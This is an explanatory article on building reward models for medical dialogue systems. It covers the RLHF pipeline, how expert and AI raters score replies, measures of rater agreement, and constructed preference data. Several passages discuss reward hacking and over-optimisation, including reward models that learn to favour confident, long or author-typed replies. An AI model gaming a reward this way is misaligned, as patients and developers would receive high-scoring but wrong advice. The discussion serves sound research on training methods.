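# Training reward models from human preference scores for domain-specific dialogue systems

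## What a reward model does in training a dialogue system

A reward model is a neural network that takes the conversation so far and one candidate reply, and returns a number predicting how much human raters would prefer that reply. Developers have a dialogue system write many replies, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the system to make high-scoring replies more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it for InstructGPT and then for ChatGPT. Within months of ChatGPT's release, developers of medical systems were adapting it.

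One early adaptation is IvyGPT, a Chinese medical consultation model from July 2023. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *IvyGPT* that training on example conversations gave them a model that could hold a conversation over several turns but could not diagnose comprehensively, as a doctor would. They then used RLHF to try to improve its diagnoses. Their method is short and fairly typical of its time, so it is a convenient example to follow step by step.

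### Why developers train a score instead of writing one

A pretrained language model has learned to predict the next word of web text, not to answer people. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model. Given the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies the right name, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. To train such a model to give useful answers, reinforcement learning needs a function that assigns each reply a number. A programmer can write that function for arithmetic but not for conversation because, as Lambert explains, nobody can define precisely enough what people want from a reply.

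*HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares two responses to a patient who types only that they have a stomachache. ChatGPT lists possible causes and suggests rest, a warm compress, over-the-counter medicine and seeing a doctor if things get worse. A human doctor asks where the pain is, how bad it is and how long it has lasted, and after two more questions suggests acute gastroenteritis. A physician who sees both first replies can choose between them without specifying in advance, as a formula would have to, when a question is better than advice and how much detail is too much.

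Comparing replies also tends to distinguish them better than scoring each one alone. In *PulseMind* (2026), a paper on a clinical dialogue model, the average absolute scores of seven models all fell between 4.01 and 4.35, so they did little to separate the best models from the middling ones.

A reward model scores the system's replies during training because there are far too many for people to score themselves. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the computing time needed to grade 96,000 replies to medical prompts. At two minutes per reply, a person would need 3,200 hours. People also can't grade the replies in advance, because every update changes what the system writes. They judge a limited sample instead, and the reward model learns from those judgements to score the rest.

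### The pipeline, from pretraining to reinforcement learning

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT and set out the version that most later systems follow.

The first step is pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of text to continue any passage plausibly. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3 in three sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues used LLaMA-33B, an existing model with 33 billion parameters.

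In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the pretrained model to imitate example replies so that it learns to answer users. For InstructGPT, hired labelers wrote replies to about 13,000 prompts. Wang and colleagues trained IvyGPT on 307,038 question-and-answer sets. Some came from the dataset released with HuatuoGPT, which they cleaned with ChatGPT's help, and others were real doctor-patient conversations from public websites. To fit the training onto four graphics processors, they used QLoRA, which compresses the original weights to four bits each and trains only a small set of added weights.

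Imitation is limited because it trains the model to reproduce one given reply word by word, with no examples of bad replies. The remaining steps treat each reply as a whole and train the model on what to avoid as well as what to copy.

Developers next sample several replies to the same context from the fine-tuned model, and raters score or rank them. This produces a set of preference pairs, each consisting of two replies to one context with the better one marked. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine replies at a time for about 33,000 prompts. Ranking produces pairs efficiently, since one ranking of nine replies yields 36 of them. For IvyGPT, Wang and colleagues sampled replies to real medical questions and conversations, including any earlier turns in the context. The scores covered informativeness, coherence, adherence to human preferences and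 factual accuracy, with real doctors' diagnoses as the standard for accuracy.

To fit the reward model, the developers need the preference pairs and a backbone, the language model whose weights the reward model starts from. They replace the backbone's last layer, which normally produces words, with one that produces a single number. Then they adjust the weights so that the preferred reply in each pair tends to score higher, using a loss that depends only on the difference between the two scores. The resulting function $r(x, y)$ scores a reply $y$ given the dialogue context $x$. Ouyang and colleagues used their fine-tuned model as the backbone. They kept the reward model at 6 billion parameters even when the dialogue model had 175 billion, because this saved computation and training at the larger size could be unstable. Wang and colleagues also started from their fine-tuned model, "for better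 generalization".

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which it scores the preferred reply higher. Guessing gets 50%. Some benchmarks are harder. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) consists mostly of picking the one right reply among four, where guessing gets 25%. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models reached 72.4% on the preferences of labelers who had contributed training data and 69.6% on those of labelers who had not. The labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so the target is noisy and these accuracies are better than they may look. The agreement rate isn't a strict ceiling, since a model that always picked the majority's favourite would match individual raters more often than they match each other.

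Reinforcement learning closes the sequence. The fine-tuned model goes in again, now under the name of policy, along with the finished reward model and a supply of prompts that need no human labels (31,000 for InstructGPT). The policy writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the policy's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. The quantity that the policy learns to maximise is the score minus a charge for drifting away from the fine-tuned model:

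$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the reply, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from that model. A reply that has become ten times as likely as it was after fine-tuning gets a penalty of about $2.3\beta$. The average of the logarithm over the policy's replies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is why the term is called a KL penalty.

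The penalty is there because a reward model is a proxy, fitted to a limited sample of replies. A policy optimised too hard against it can produce replies that score well but read badly, which is called over-optimisation. Wang and colleagues added a similar constraint, and warned that without it the model could favour extremely high-scoring answers that "may not necessarily be good answers".

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, trained with this sequence, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-sized GPT-3. Developers can also repeat the later steps, collecting new judgements on the improved policy's replies and fitting a new reward model to them. Outside reinforcement learning, a finished reward model can filter training data or pick the best of N replies when someone asks a question. The latter is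 called best-of-N sampling and does not change the policy's weights.

IvyGPT is an early system. By 2026, RLHF has become one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. For other tasks, developers increasingly have a language model check each reply against a rubric, a written list of criteria, as Plesner and colleagues do for medical, legal and financial questions. *PrivMedChat* (2026) still uses the older method for medical dialogue, with SFT, a reward model fitted to preference pairs, and PPO.

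### What a specialist domain changes

Ouyang and colleagues recruited their labelers through a freelancing site and a data-labelling company, then screened them with a test. But a medical developer needs raters who can tell a correct diagnosis from a fluent but wrong one, and they are scarce and expensive. Zhang and colleagues suspect that annotators' weak medical knowledge is one reason ChatGPT does relatively poorly in medicine. *Zhongjing* (2023), a paper on another Chinese medical model, describes a reward model trained on rankings from six annotators, who worked through 20,000 items. Google had more resources for AMIE, its medical dialogue system. The reward model in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) learned partly from clinical experts' preferences, including their judgements on cardiology and breast cancer cases.

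Mistakes also do more harm in specialised domains. Little harm follows if raters favour the warmer of two cover letters, but they may also favour the warmer of two replies about a drug dose and miss that the dose is wrong. The reward model then learns to give the error a high score, and reinforcement learning makes the error more common. *PrivMedChat* treats the limit on drift as critical in medical settings because it guards against reward hacking (raising the score without improving the reply) and losses in safety.

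Such errors are easy to miss, particularly when they depend on an earlier turn. The HuatuoGPT paper uses a doctor's replies in a stomachache consultation to illustrate good practice, but the doctor blames snail noodles after the patient reports eating crayfish. A rater must read the earlier turns to catch this mistake, and a reward model needs the same context.

Another difficulty is that standard RLHF treats one prompt and one reply as a complete episode, ignoring how the reply affects later turns. In a consultation, the best reply is often a question whose value depends on what the patient says next, but the reward model has to score it before the patient answers. Wang and colleagues included the dialogue history when they sampled replies for scoring. During reinforcement learning, however, they cut the maximum context from 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 256 to save memory,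 and a consultation of any real length won't fit in 256 tokens.

Domain-specific preference data is also scarce. Tülu 3, an open general-purpose model from 2024, used roughly a million preference pairs, by Lambert's account. The reward model in *ChiMed-GPT* (2023), again for Chinese medicine, had 3,800 training instances, with 100 more for validation and 100 for testing. On 100 independent comparisons, a measured accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the true figure could be close to 60% or close to 80%. Data can be even scarcer in other professions. Plesner and colleagues had 3,600 medical tasks to train on, but only 225 in law and 269 in finance.

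### What the IvyGPT paper leaves out

Wang and colleagues report learning rates, batch sizes and the number of GPUs, but not how many ratings they collected or how accurate the reward model was. Readers therefore cannot tell whether it predicted preferences much better than chance.

They also don't compare backbones, so they have no evidence for their claim that starting from the fine-tuned model improves generalisation. They seem to have borrowed the claim from the HuatuoGPT paper, which made it in the same words two months earlier. *Zhongjing*, from August 2023, instead starts its reward model from the medical base model before fine-tuning, on the grounds that the fine-tuned model had picked up too much chat ability, which might interfere with scoring. Both arguments are plausible, but the Zhongjing team didn't test its choice either.

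The oddest gap in the IvyGPT paper is who scored the replies. It says humans did, but the next sentence says a "scoring LLM" evaluates each response and assigns the score. The HuatuoGPT paper has an almost identical paragraph, except that "an LLM, such as ChatGPT" scores the replies. Wang and colleagues seem to have adapted that paragraph, changed the rater to a human and left the sentence about the scoring LLM as it was. The paper doesn't show whether they also changed the procedure. If they didn't, IvyGPT's reward model was trained on a language model's scores, checked against doctors' diagnoses, and what the paper calls human feedback came mostly from ChatGPT.

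## Who rates the replies, and by which criteria

Six raters, all medical postgraduates or practising physicians, supplied the judgements for the reward model in *Zhongjing*. The paper explains how the team chose the conversations, what the raters looked for and what happened when they disagreed, so its method is easier to follow than IvyGPT's.

### A rating exercise, step by step

A developer first chooses conversations for the model to reply to. The Zhongjing team took 10,000 at random from the model's training set and added 10,000 new ones, so that the reward model would learn from both familiar and unfamiliar material. A model usually replies better to conversations it has trained on, so raters who saw only those would have seen too few of the mistakes it makes with new patients.

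The team split each dialogue into turns, and the raters judged every turn separately. A rater can therefore mark down one bad reply in a long consultation without penalizing the good ones around it. But nobody judges the consultation as a whole, so a model could ask sensible questions, never reach a diagnosis, and still rank well.

In Zhongjing, the model writes four different replies to each turn (K = 4), which gives six pairs per ranking. The total number of pairs is uncertain, because the paper describes the 20,000 items as data samples in one place and as sentences written by the model in another. Four replies to each of 20,000 turns would make 120,000 pairs, while 20,000 replies in groups of four would make 30,000.

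Raters also need to see the earlier turns, as the crayfish mistake showed. In the HealthBench test set, physicians judge whether a chatbot's reply to a health question meets a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked necessary information, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Nobody had the information missing from those conversations, but a rater who can't see an earlier turn is in much the same position.

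The choice of raters depends partly on money. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images as well as text, the developers offered expert raters $250 an hour. Even physicians aren't qualified to judge every case. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients in 41 scenarios. One, a gastroenterologist, rated 22 scenarios as "comparable" instead of choosing, mostly in cases outside gastroenterology. Zhongjing's multi-turn training dialogues covered 14 medical departments, and its six raters can't have been specialists in all of them. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more when they judged within their own specialty. However, they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded, so they could have missed a real effect.

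Raters can either score each reply or rank the replies. Zhongjing's raters ranked them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used a compromise in which raters saw two replies side by side but scored each separately from 1 to 5.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scoring with pairwise comparison, using practising lawyers as raters. The researchers prompted a language model to write documents for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Lawyers scored documents against a detailed rubric and also compared them in pairs. The comparisons recovered the intended order far better, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150 for the rubric scores (1 would be a perfect match). The comparisons also took less than half as long.

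A single comparison was much less reliable than that correlation suggests. The lawyers' individual choices matched the intended order about 67% of the time, compared with 54% for the rubric scores. The correlation is high because it pools about 51 comparisons per task, whereas each Zhongjing ranking comes from two or three people. The result also depends on the rubrics used and on quality differences that Yang and colleagues created artificially, so it doesn't show that rubrics always do badly.

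Developers need a rule for when raters disagree. For Zhongjing, two raters independently ranked each set of four replies, and a third medical expert settled the order when their rankings differed. Four replies can be ranked in 24 ways, and two raters who agree on five of the six pairs still produce different rankings. If the team applied the rule strictly, the third expert must have been needed often. Hosking and colleagues instead averaged the raters' scores, which preserves some information about how close the decision was, whereas a tie-breaker's ranking gives a narrow preference the same weight as an obvious one.

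### Zhongjing's nine abilities

Zhongjing's raters judged replies on nine abilities, grouped under safety, professionalism and fluency. The table lists them from most to least important.

| Dimension | Ability | What the reply must do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Accuracy | Give scientifically correct medical information, and admit it when the answer is unknown |
| Safety | Safety | Protect the patient, and refuse to give advice that may cause harm |
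| Safety | Ethics | Follow medical ethics while respecting the patient's choices |
| Professionalism | Comprehension | Understand what the patient is asking and needs |
| Professionalism | Clarity | Explain complex medical matters concisely, in terms the patient can follow |
| Professionalism | Initiative | Ask about the patient's condition when more information is needed |
| Fluency | Coherence | Make logical sense and leave out irrelevant material |
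| Fluency | Consistency | Keep to one style, without contradictions |
| Fluency | Warm tone | Sound friendly, never cold or too brief |

If two abilities conflict, raters go by the one higher in the table. For example, they prefer a curt reply that gives the right dose of a painkiller to one that gives the wrong dose, however kindly.

The table ranks initiative below clarity, even though the team describes asking the patient questions as essential to medical dialogue. A rater who followed the table literally could therefore prefer a clear explanation to a question that a doctor would need to ask first. The rater could avoid this by treating a premature diagnosis as inaccurate, but the table doesn't include that instruction.

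*ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter order of criteria for a later medical reward model. It compares two replies first on safety violations, such as toxic advice or severe fabrication. If they tie, it compares accuracy and completeness, and it considers extras such as empathy only if they tie again. Under both schemes, a pleasant manner cannot make up for a dangerous error when replies are compared.

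Ranking is also weak when every reply is wrong, because the raters still have to put one at the top and the reward model learns to favour the least bad error. For questions beyond the model's ability, where all four replies might contain wrong information, the Zhongjing team rewrote the replies by hand as answers such as "I'm sorry, I don't know" to make the model more aware of its limits.

Such a rule is probably necessary, because raters tend to dislike replies that don't answer. Hosking and colleagues found that, of the faults they studied, refusing a reasonable request lowered a reply's overall score the most. An honest "I don't know" would therefore often score lower than a confident wrong answer unless somebody intervened. But a model could also learn to say it too often. The Zhongjing paper doesn't report how many replies were rewritten, so the size of that risk is hard to judge.

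### How nurses ranked replies for Polaris

Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues (2024), in *Polaris*, had nurses rank several candidate replies from a language model that talks to patients by voice. The model is part of Hippocratic AI's Polaris system, which reviews medication, checks symptoms and follows up after a hospital stay, but doesn't diagnose. Other language models in the system check matters such as drug doses and lab results, and pass instructions to the one that speaks.

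These nurses came from the group that had acted out calls with people playing patients to produce example conversations for training. For each ranking, they saw the context, the conversation so far and any instructions from the other models. Mukherjee and colleagues told them to put medical safety and accuracy above everything else. The nurses then considered empathy, bedside manner, how well the reply educated the patient and other conversational qualities.

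Polaris differs most from Zhongjing when none of the replies is good enough. A nurse who found no acceptable reply wrote an ideal one, which still had to carry out the other models' instructions. The developers then paired the nurse's reply, marked as the better one, with each of the model's replies, but did not pair the model's replies with each other. They also discarded any pair whose better reply was unacceptable. If a nurse rejected all four candidates, an ordinary ranking would produce six pairs that each reward a bad reply for being slightly better than another, while the Polaris method would produce four pairs that each reward a reply the nurse considers right.

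A nurse's reply is also a more useful training example than "I don't know", because it shows what the model should have said. However, in every pair a person wrote the better reply and a machine wrote the worse one, so a reward model could learn to recognise how nurses write and give little weight to the medical content.

Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MedFabric*, found a shortcut of this kind in an older medical dataset, where people had written the true answers and a language model had written the false ones. A simple classifier using only surface features told them apart 80–88% of the time. When a language model had written both versions, the same approach did about as well as chance. Mukherjee and colleagues could have reduced the problem by having a model rephrase the nurses' replies, but they don't describe doing so.

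The paper also doesn't report how many nurses ranked the replies. Its figure of more than 1,100 nurses is for those who tested the system by posing as patients.

### What the criteria mean

Most rating schemes include some version of factuality, coherence, consistency, informativeness and tone. For example, a patient might mention early in a conversation that they take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and later ask whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. A good reply might be: "It's best to avoid ibuprofen, because it can cause bleeding if you take it with warfarin. Paracetamol is usually safer. Have you hit your head recently?" Each reply in the table fails mainly on one criterion.

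| Criterion | Definition | A reply that fails | What the rater needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Its statements are true | "Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, so you can take it now. Have you hit your head recently?" | Medical knowledge or a reference answer |
| Coherence | Its sentences follow from one another and stay on the subject | "Avoid ibuprofen. Many people sleep badly in summer. Therefore, have you hit your head?" | The reply |
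| Consistency | It contradicts neither itself nor the earlier conversation | "As you take no other medicines, ibuprofen should be fine." | The reply and the earlier turns |
| Informativeness | It gives or asks for what the patient's problem requires | "Some painkillers don't suit everyone." | The reply, plus medical knowledge to notice what is missing |
| Tone | Its manner suits the patient's situation | "No ibuprofen. You should have known that. Take paracetamol." | The reply and some idea of the patient's state of mind |

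The consistency example would look reasonable to a rater who saw only the last question. The factuality example reads as smoothly as the good reply, so a rater who doesn't know about the two drugs won't spot the error, however carefully they read. Raters without medical knowledge can judge informativeness only in part. They can see that the reply about painkillers is vague, but not that a headache in someone taking warfarin calls for a question about head injuries.

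Developers don't always define criteria such as "consistency" in the same way. Hosking and colleagues call a reply inconsistent if it misrepresents the user's request, and have a separate category for replies that contradict themselves. Zhongjing's "consistency" covers contradictions and changes of style. Consistency results from two papers may therefore measure different things.

Untrained raters also find it hard to judge each criterion separately. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a reply to a different request. Such replies are irrelevant but no less true, and the instructions told raters to judge truth regardless of the request. The raters still said these replies had more factual errors. They seem to have found fault with a reply in general once they had decided it was bad.

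*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern for news summaries. Crowd workers failed to distinguish between coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and their ratings of coherence and relevance had almost no relation to the experts' ratings. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers also judged tone differently from trained experts, giving higher average scores on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy.

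Untrained raters who score a reply on nine abilities may just record the same general impression nine times. Zhongjing's medical raters probably did better, but the team would need to publish separate ratings for each ability to show it.

### How often raters agree

A reward model can only learn a preference that raters apply with some consistency, so developers often measure agreement between two raters. The simplest measure is the percentage of items to which both gave the same rating. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians who scored AI answers agreed 77% of the time on one set of teaching cases and 88% on cases from an emergency room.

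Percentages can flatter the raters. If nearly all the answers are wrong, two people who mark at random but usually choose "wrong" will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

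*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) shows how much difference correcting for chance agreement makes. Ten physicians marked answers from five language models as correct or incorrect. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84% of the answers on average, but their average kappa was only 0.61. The gap was widest for the weakest models. One of these models got about 14% of its answers right, so two raters who randomly marked 14% of its answers as correct would have agreed on about 76% of them.

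Kappa can understate agreement when nearly all the preferences point the same way. In *Think Like a Doctor*, kappa was slightly below zero even though the physicians agreed fairly often. Most of their choices favoured the same simulator, which left little room for agreement above the level expected by chance. Readers therefore need the raw percentage of agreement and the spread of answers as well as kappa.

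Some agreement figures are almost uninformative. *Med-RewardBench* (2025) reports that when three general practitioners chose the better of competing medical replies, at least two of the three agreed every time. That result was inevitable if each choice was between two replies and ties were not allowed. The Zhongjing paper describes its ranking procedure but gives no agreement figure.

HealthBench provides the largest sample, with 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas calculate that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked a criterion as met 77% of the time, and two people who did so at random would disagree in about 35% of cases. The physicians therefore agreed more often than they would by chance, but by a smaller margin than one might infer from the 22.5% alone.

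Unusually strict or lenient physicians explain little of the disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on how a particular physician saw a particular case, or on chance. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most extreme physicians, the disagreement rate fell by just 0.06 percentage points. Replacing the harshest raters will therefore do little to make labels more consistent. Having more people judge each reply should help more, because individual reactions partly cancel out.

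Disagreement was low for replies that were clearly good or clearly bad, and high for those in between. This matters for reward models because the replies in a ranking all come from the same fine-tuned system and are often similar in quality. Disagreement also varied by theme. Physicians disagreed most often about whether a reply had sought the right context (30% of cases), which is one of the most important things for a medical reward model to learn.

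Better instructions can help experts agree. After *Multimodal RewardBench* improved its instructions, the share of replies on which all three experts agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%. *Thomson* (2026) recommends checking draft guidelines against a list of common faults before any expert sees them, because expert time is too expensive to spend on finding unclear instructions.

More specific criteria may help too. Geng and colleagues had licensed physicians check medical replies against a rubric written for each question, and reported a weighted kappa of 0.88. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.61 from the German study, because a weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses and the physicians had narrower questions to answer. Raters can also apply a rubric consistently even if it misses what makes a reply good, and the lawyers' rubric scores in *JudgmentBench*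 are a reason to check for this.

### Errors that raters miss

Raters can also agree and all be wrong, particularly about facts. Hosking and colleagues tested this by asking crowd workers to check model-written news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error. The workers agreed least on factuality, at 0.64 on a scale similar to kappa, and most on refusals, at 0.94. Checking a factual claim takes more work than spotting a refusal, because the worker has to look it up. The instructions asked workers to use Google or Wikipedia, but many apparently didn't.

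The researchers then told the models to write in different styles and carefully checked a sample of the replies themselves. They found factual errors in 20.3% of the replies in the ordinary style, while the crowd workers reported errors in 4.3%. For assertive replies, the researchers' figure rose to 24.6% and the crowd workers' fell to 2.2%. The gap was smallest for cautious replies, where the researchers found errors in 12.5% and the crowd workers in 7.1%. The crowd workers therefore reported the fewest errors in the assertive replies, although those contained about twice as many as the cautious ones.

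The researchers' figures are rough. They checked 300 replies across five styles, so each percentage is based on about 60 replies. They also knew what they were looking for and had no special expertise in the subjects. But a few mistakes by the researchers wouldn't change the finding that the crowd missed most of the errors in the ordinary and assertive replies.

Factual errors lowered a reply's overall score far less than refusals did, while assertive replies tended to score well, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality. Some of that correlation may be because good replies also sound confident, but a reward model trained on such scores would learn to score confident replies higher either way. A simple improvement is to have raters check for specific errors before they give an overall score. Hosking and colleagues found that, with this order, the overall score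 reflected nearly all the errors more closely.

Recent studies suggest that doctors often miss errors in AI-written replies, as crowd workers might be expected to. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises a study in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit the drafts before sending them. All but one physician sent at least one reply with an error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

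Physicians can also give up a correct opinion after reading a wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's advice. The advice raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the model was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer only 64.6% of the time, with a wide margin of error (51% to 78%). Neither study asked physicians to rank replies for a reward model, and a rater who compares several replies may be more critical than a busy doctor who edits one. Still, a rater also reads the model's answer before settling on their own, so they are open to the same influence.

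Kwok and colleagues studied something closer to the rating task. They showed three people with biomedical training a question, a short passage of evidence and two nearly identical answers, one of which contained a false detail. In one pair, the only difference was whether mortality had increased in patients "with" or "without" head injuries. The raters agreed with one another moderately well (kappa 0.42), but their majority verdict on the errors scored only 53.3 on a measure where guessing gives about 50. Adding more raters of the same kind wouldn't have fixed that, because the raters tended to make the same mistakes.

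The test was deliberately hard because Kwok and colleagues kept only false answers that had already fooled a language model. Ordinary mistakes in medical dialogue should be easier to spot. About 14% of the supposed errors in the sample were not factual errors. Kwok and colleagues call the raters expert clinicians in the abstract, but suggest in the limitations section that licensed clinicians would give a firmer result.

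In the same experiments, the best language model scored about 60 without any evidence to consult. With the correct source passage, a strong model reached 91, and with a wrong passage it fell to about 35. Kwok and colleagues didn't run this comparison on people, but it suggests that a rater with the right reference could catch far more than one who relies on memory. IvyGPT's developers sensibly used real doctors' diagnoses as the standard for accuracy. However, the reference has to be right for the particular patient, and nobody has written one for many open-ended questions.

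Missed errors also weaken a priority order such as Zhongjing's. Accuracy comes first in the table, but raters can use it to choose between two replies only if they notice that one is wrong. Otherwise the replies appear equally accurate, and raters choose on clarity, coherence and warmth.

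## Preference data made without human ratings

Developers who can't afford thousands of expert comparisons can instead ask a language model which of two replies is better, assume that some authors write better replies than others, or create bad replies on purpose. But a reward model learns whatever separates the preferred replies from the rejected ones. In constructed data, that may be something much simpler than quality, such as length or writing style.

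### Scores from a language model

For HuatuoGPT, Zhang and colleagues used their fine-tuned model to generate several replies to each real question or conversation. A language model then scored each reply on the four criteria that IvyGPT's paper also lists, including informativeness and factual accuracy, with the real doctor's diagnosis as the reference. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). IvyGPT may have been trained this way too, but its paper is unclear about who did the scoring.

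Zhang and colleagues give ChatGPT as an example of a scorer, which is an awkward choice because they also complain that it does poorly in Chinese medicine and never asks patients questions. The doctor's diagnosis should help ChatGPT judge accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a dose is right or whether the best response to a patient's first message is a question. None of the four scoring criteria mentions asking questions either.

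A reward model trained on ChatGPT's scores could learn ChatGPT's stylistic preferences. Zhang and colleagues describe doctors' online replies as short, informal and sometimes incoherent, because doctors are pressed for time, while ChatGPT writes long replies with bullet points. HuatuoGPT was fine-tuned on about 130,000 examples from ChatGPT and 96,000 from doctors, so its sampled replies could resemble either. If ChatGPT scores longer replies as more informative, the reward model will learn to do the same. But it can't learn to distinguish human writing from machine writing, because HuatuoGPT wrote all the replies being scored.

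Zhang and colleagues report that HuatuoGPT asked follow-up questions after RLAIF but not before it, which suggests that the scores didn't simply reward ChatGPT's habits. They don't say how often either version did so. Physicians preferred the finished model to ChatGPT on 52% of 100 single questions and in 58% of 50 longer consultations. Neither result is clearly different from an even split. These comparisons also tested the dialogue model rather than the scores used to train it.

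### How closely AI raters match clinicians

Later studies have compared language models' judgements directly with clinicians', and the results depend heavily on what they judge. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two clinicians and a panel of three language models read 95 simulated emergency consultations and decided whether a chatbot had given in to the patient. The panel agreed with each clinician about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.94 to 0.96. However, the panel never used the label "avoidance", which one clinician gave to 5% of the conversations and the other to 11%.

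Language models did much worse at noticing what a reply had left out. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with three kinds of rubric. The chance that a model would score a randomly chosen complete reply above a randomly chosen incomplete one ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. A model with extra biomedical training did no better than a general one. Worked examples in the prompt made the models call more replies incomplete, but didn't make them better at telling which ones were.

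Even when a language model and a clinician both called a reply incomplete, they fully agreed on the reason only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on a pregnant patient's abdomen, while the model flagged the lack of a warning about conditions such as preeclampsia. A reward model trained on the language model's verdicts would learn to penalize the wrong omissions.

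The higher scores in this study came from HealthBench, where DeLucia and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to work out which replies met the physicians' criteria. On the other dataset, where clinicians had marked the omissions themselves, the best result was 0.56. The study is a limited guide to reward modelling because newer models have surpassed its strongest judge, GPT-5 Mini, and because its measure compares replies to different questions, whereas a preference pair compares two replies to the same question.

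*DischargeSim* (2025) is closer to the task of making preference pairs. In 49 cases, a nurse and a physician each chose the better of two simulated conversations about leaving hospital. They agreed with each other 85.7% of the time, and a language model agreed with them 79.6% of the time, a difference of about three cases.

Clinicians sometimes agree too little for their ratings to be a useful standard. In *DischargeBench* (2026), the average correlation between physicians' ratings of conversation quality had a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.49, based on 20 shared cases. The language model's agreement with physicians fell in much the same range, so the comparison can't show whether the model was a good rater.

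The choice of language model can also change the labels. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* had three models score answers to difficult diagnostic cases on a 19-point rubric. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched physicians' scores 68% of the time, about as often as the physicians matched each other. The rate was 30% for GPT-5 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.6, though Claude matched physicians better than Gemini did on some other tasks.

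A few expert scores can improve an AI rater considerably. In the same study, fine-tuning a smaller open model on 93 physician-scored answers from just two of the diagnostic cases raised its agreement with physicians from 46% to 61%. Putting five scored examples in the prompt was less reliable and made agreement worse on some tasks. A developer with only a hundred or so expert scores might therefore do better to calibrate an AI rater with them than to train a reward model on them directly. This still needs testing on dialogue, since the study used answers to written cases.

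Developers also need to check an AI rater on each criterion separately, because one that rates coherence well may rate safety poorly. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five AI judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Combining the judges into a jury helped only a little.

### Ranking replies by their author

*ChiMed-GPT* used no raters. It began with 4,000 medical questions, each with a doctor's answer marked as accepted and an answer from BenTsao, an early Chinese medical model, marked as rejected. A reward model trained on these pairs reached 98% accuracy on the validation set after about 200 training steps.

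The paper calls this overfitting, but an overfitted model would do badly on validation pairs, and this one did very well. More likely, doctors' answers and BenTsao's differ in some obvious way, so the reward model could tell them apart without evaluating their medical content. High pairwise accuracy on constructed data can therefore be a sign of this problem.

To make the task harder, the developers added answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They assumed that the doctor's answer was best, followed by GPT-4's, GPT-3.5's and BenTsao's, and paired each answer only with the one ranked just below it. This produced three pairs per question, or 11,400 pairs from the 3,800 training questions. Validation accuracy fell, as intended.

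The extra answers rule out some shortcuts. In the paper's examples, doctors and BenTsao tend to write briefly and GPT-3.5 at more length. A rule that favours short answers would often correctly rank the doctor above GPT-4, but it would also wrongly rank BenTsao above GPT-3.5. The reward model can still learn to recognise all four authors and give each a fixed score, which would fit the labels because they depend only on who wrote the answer.

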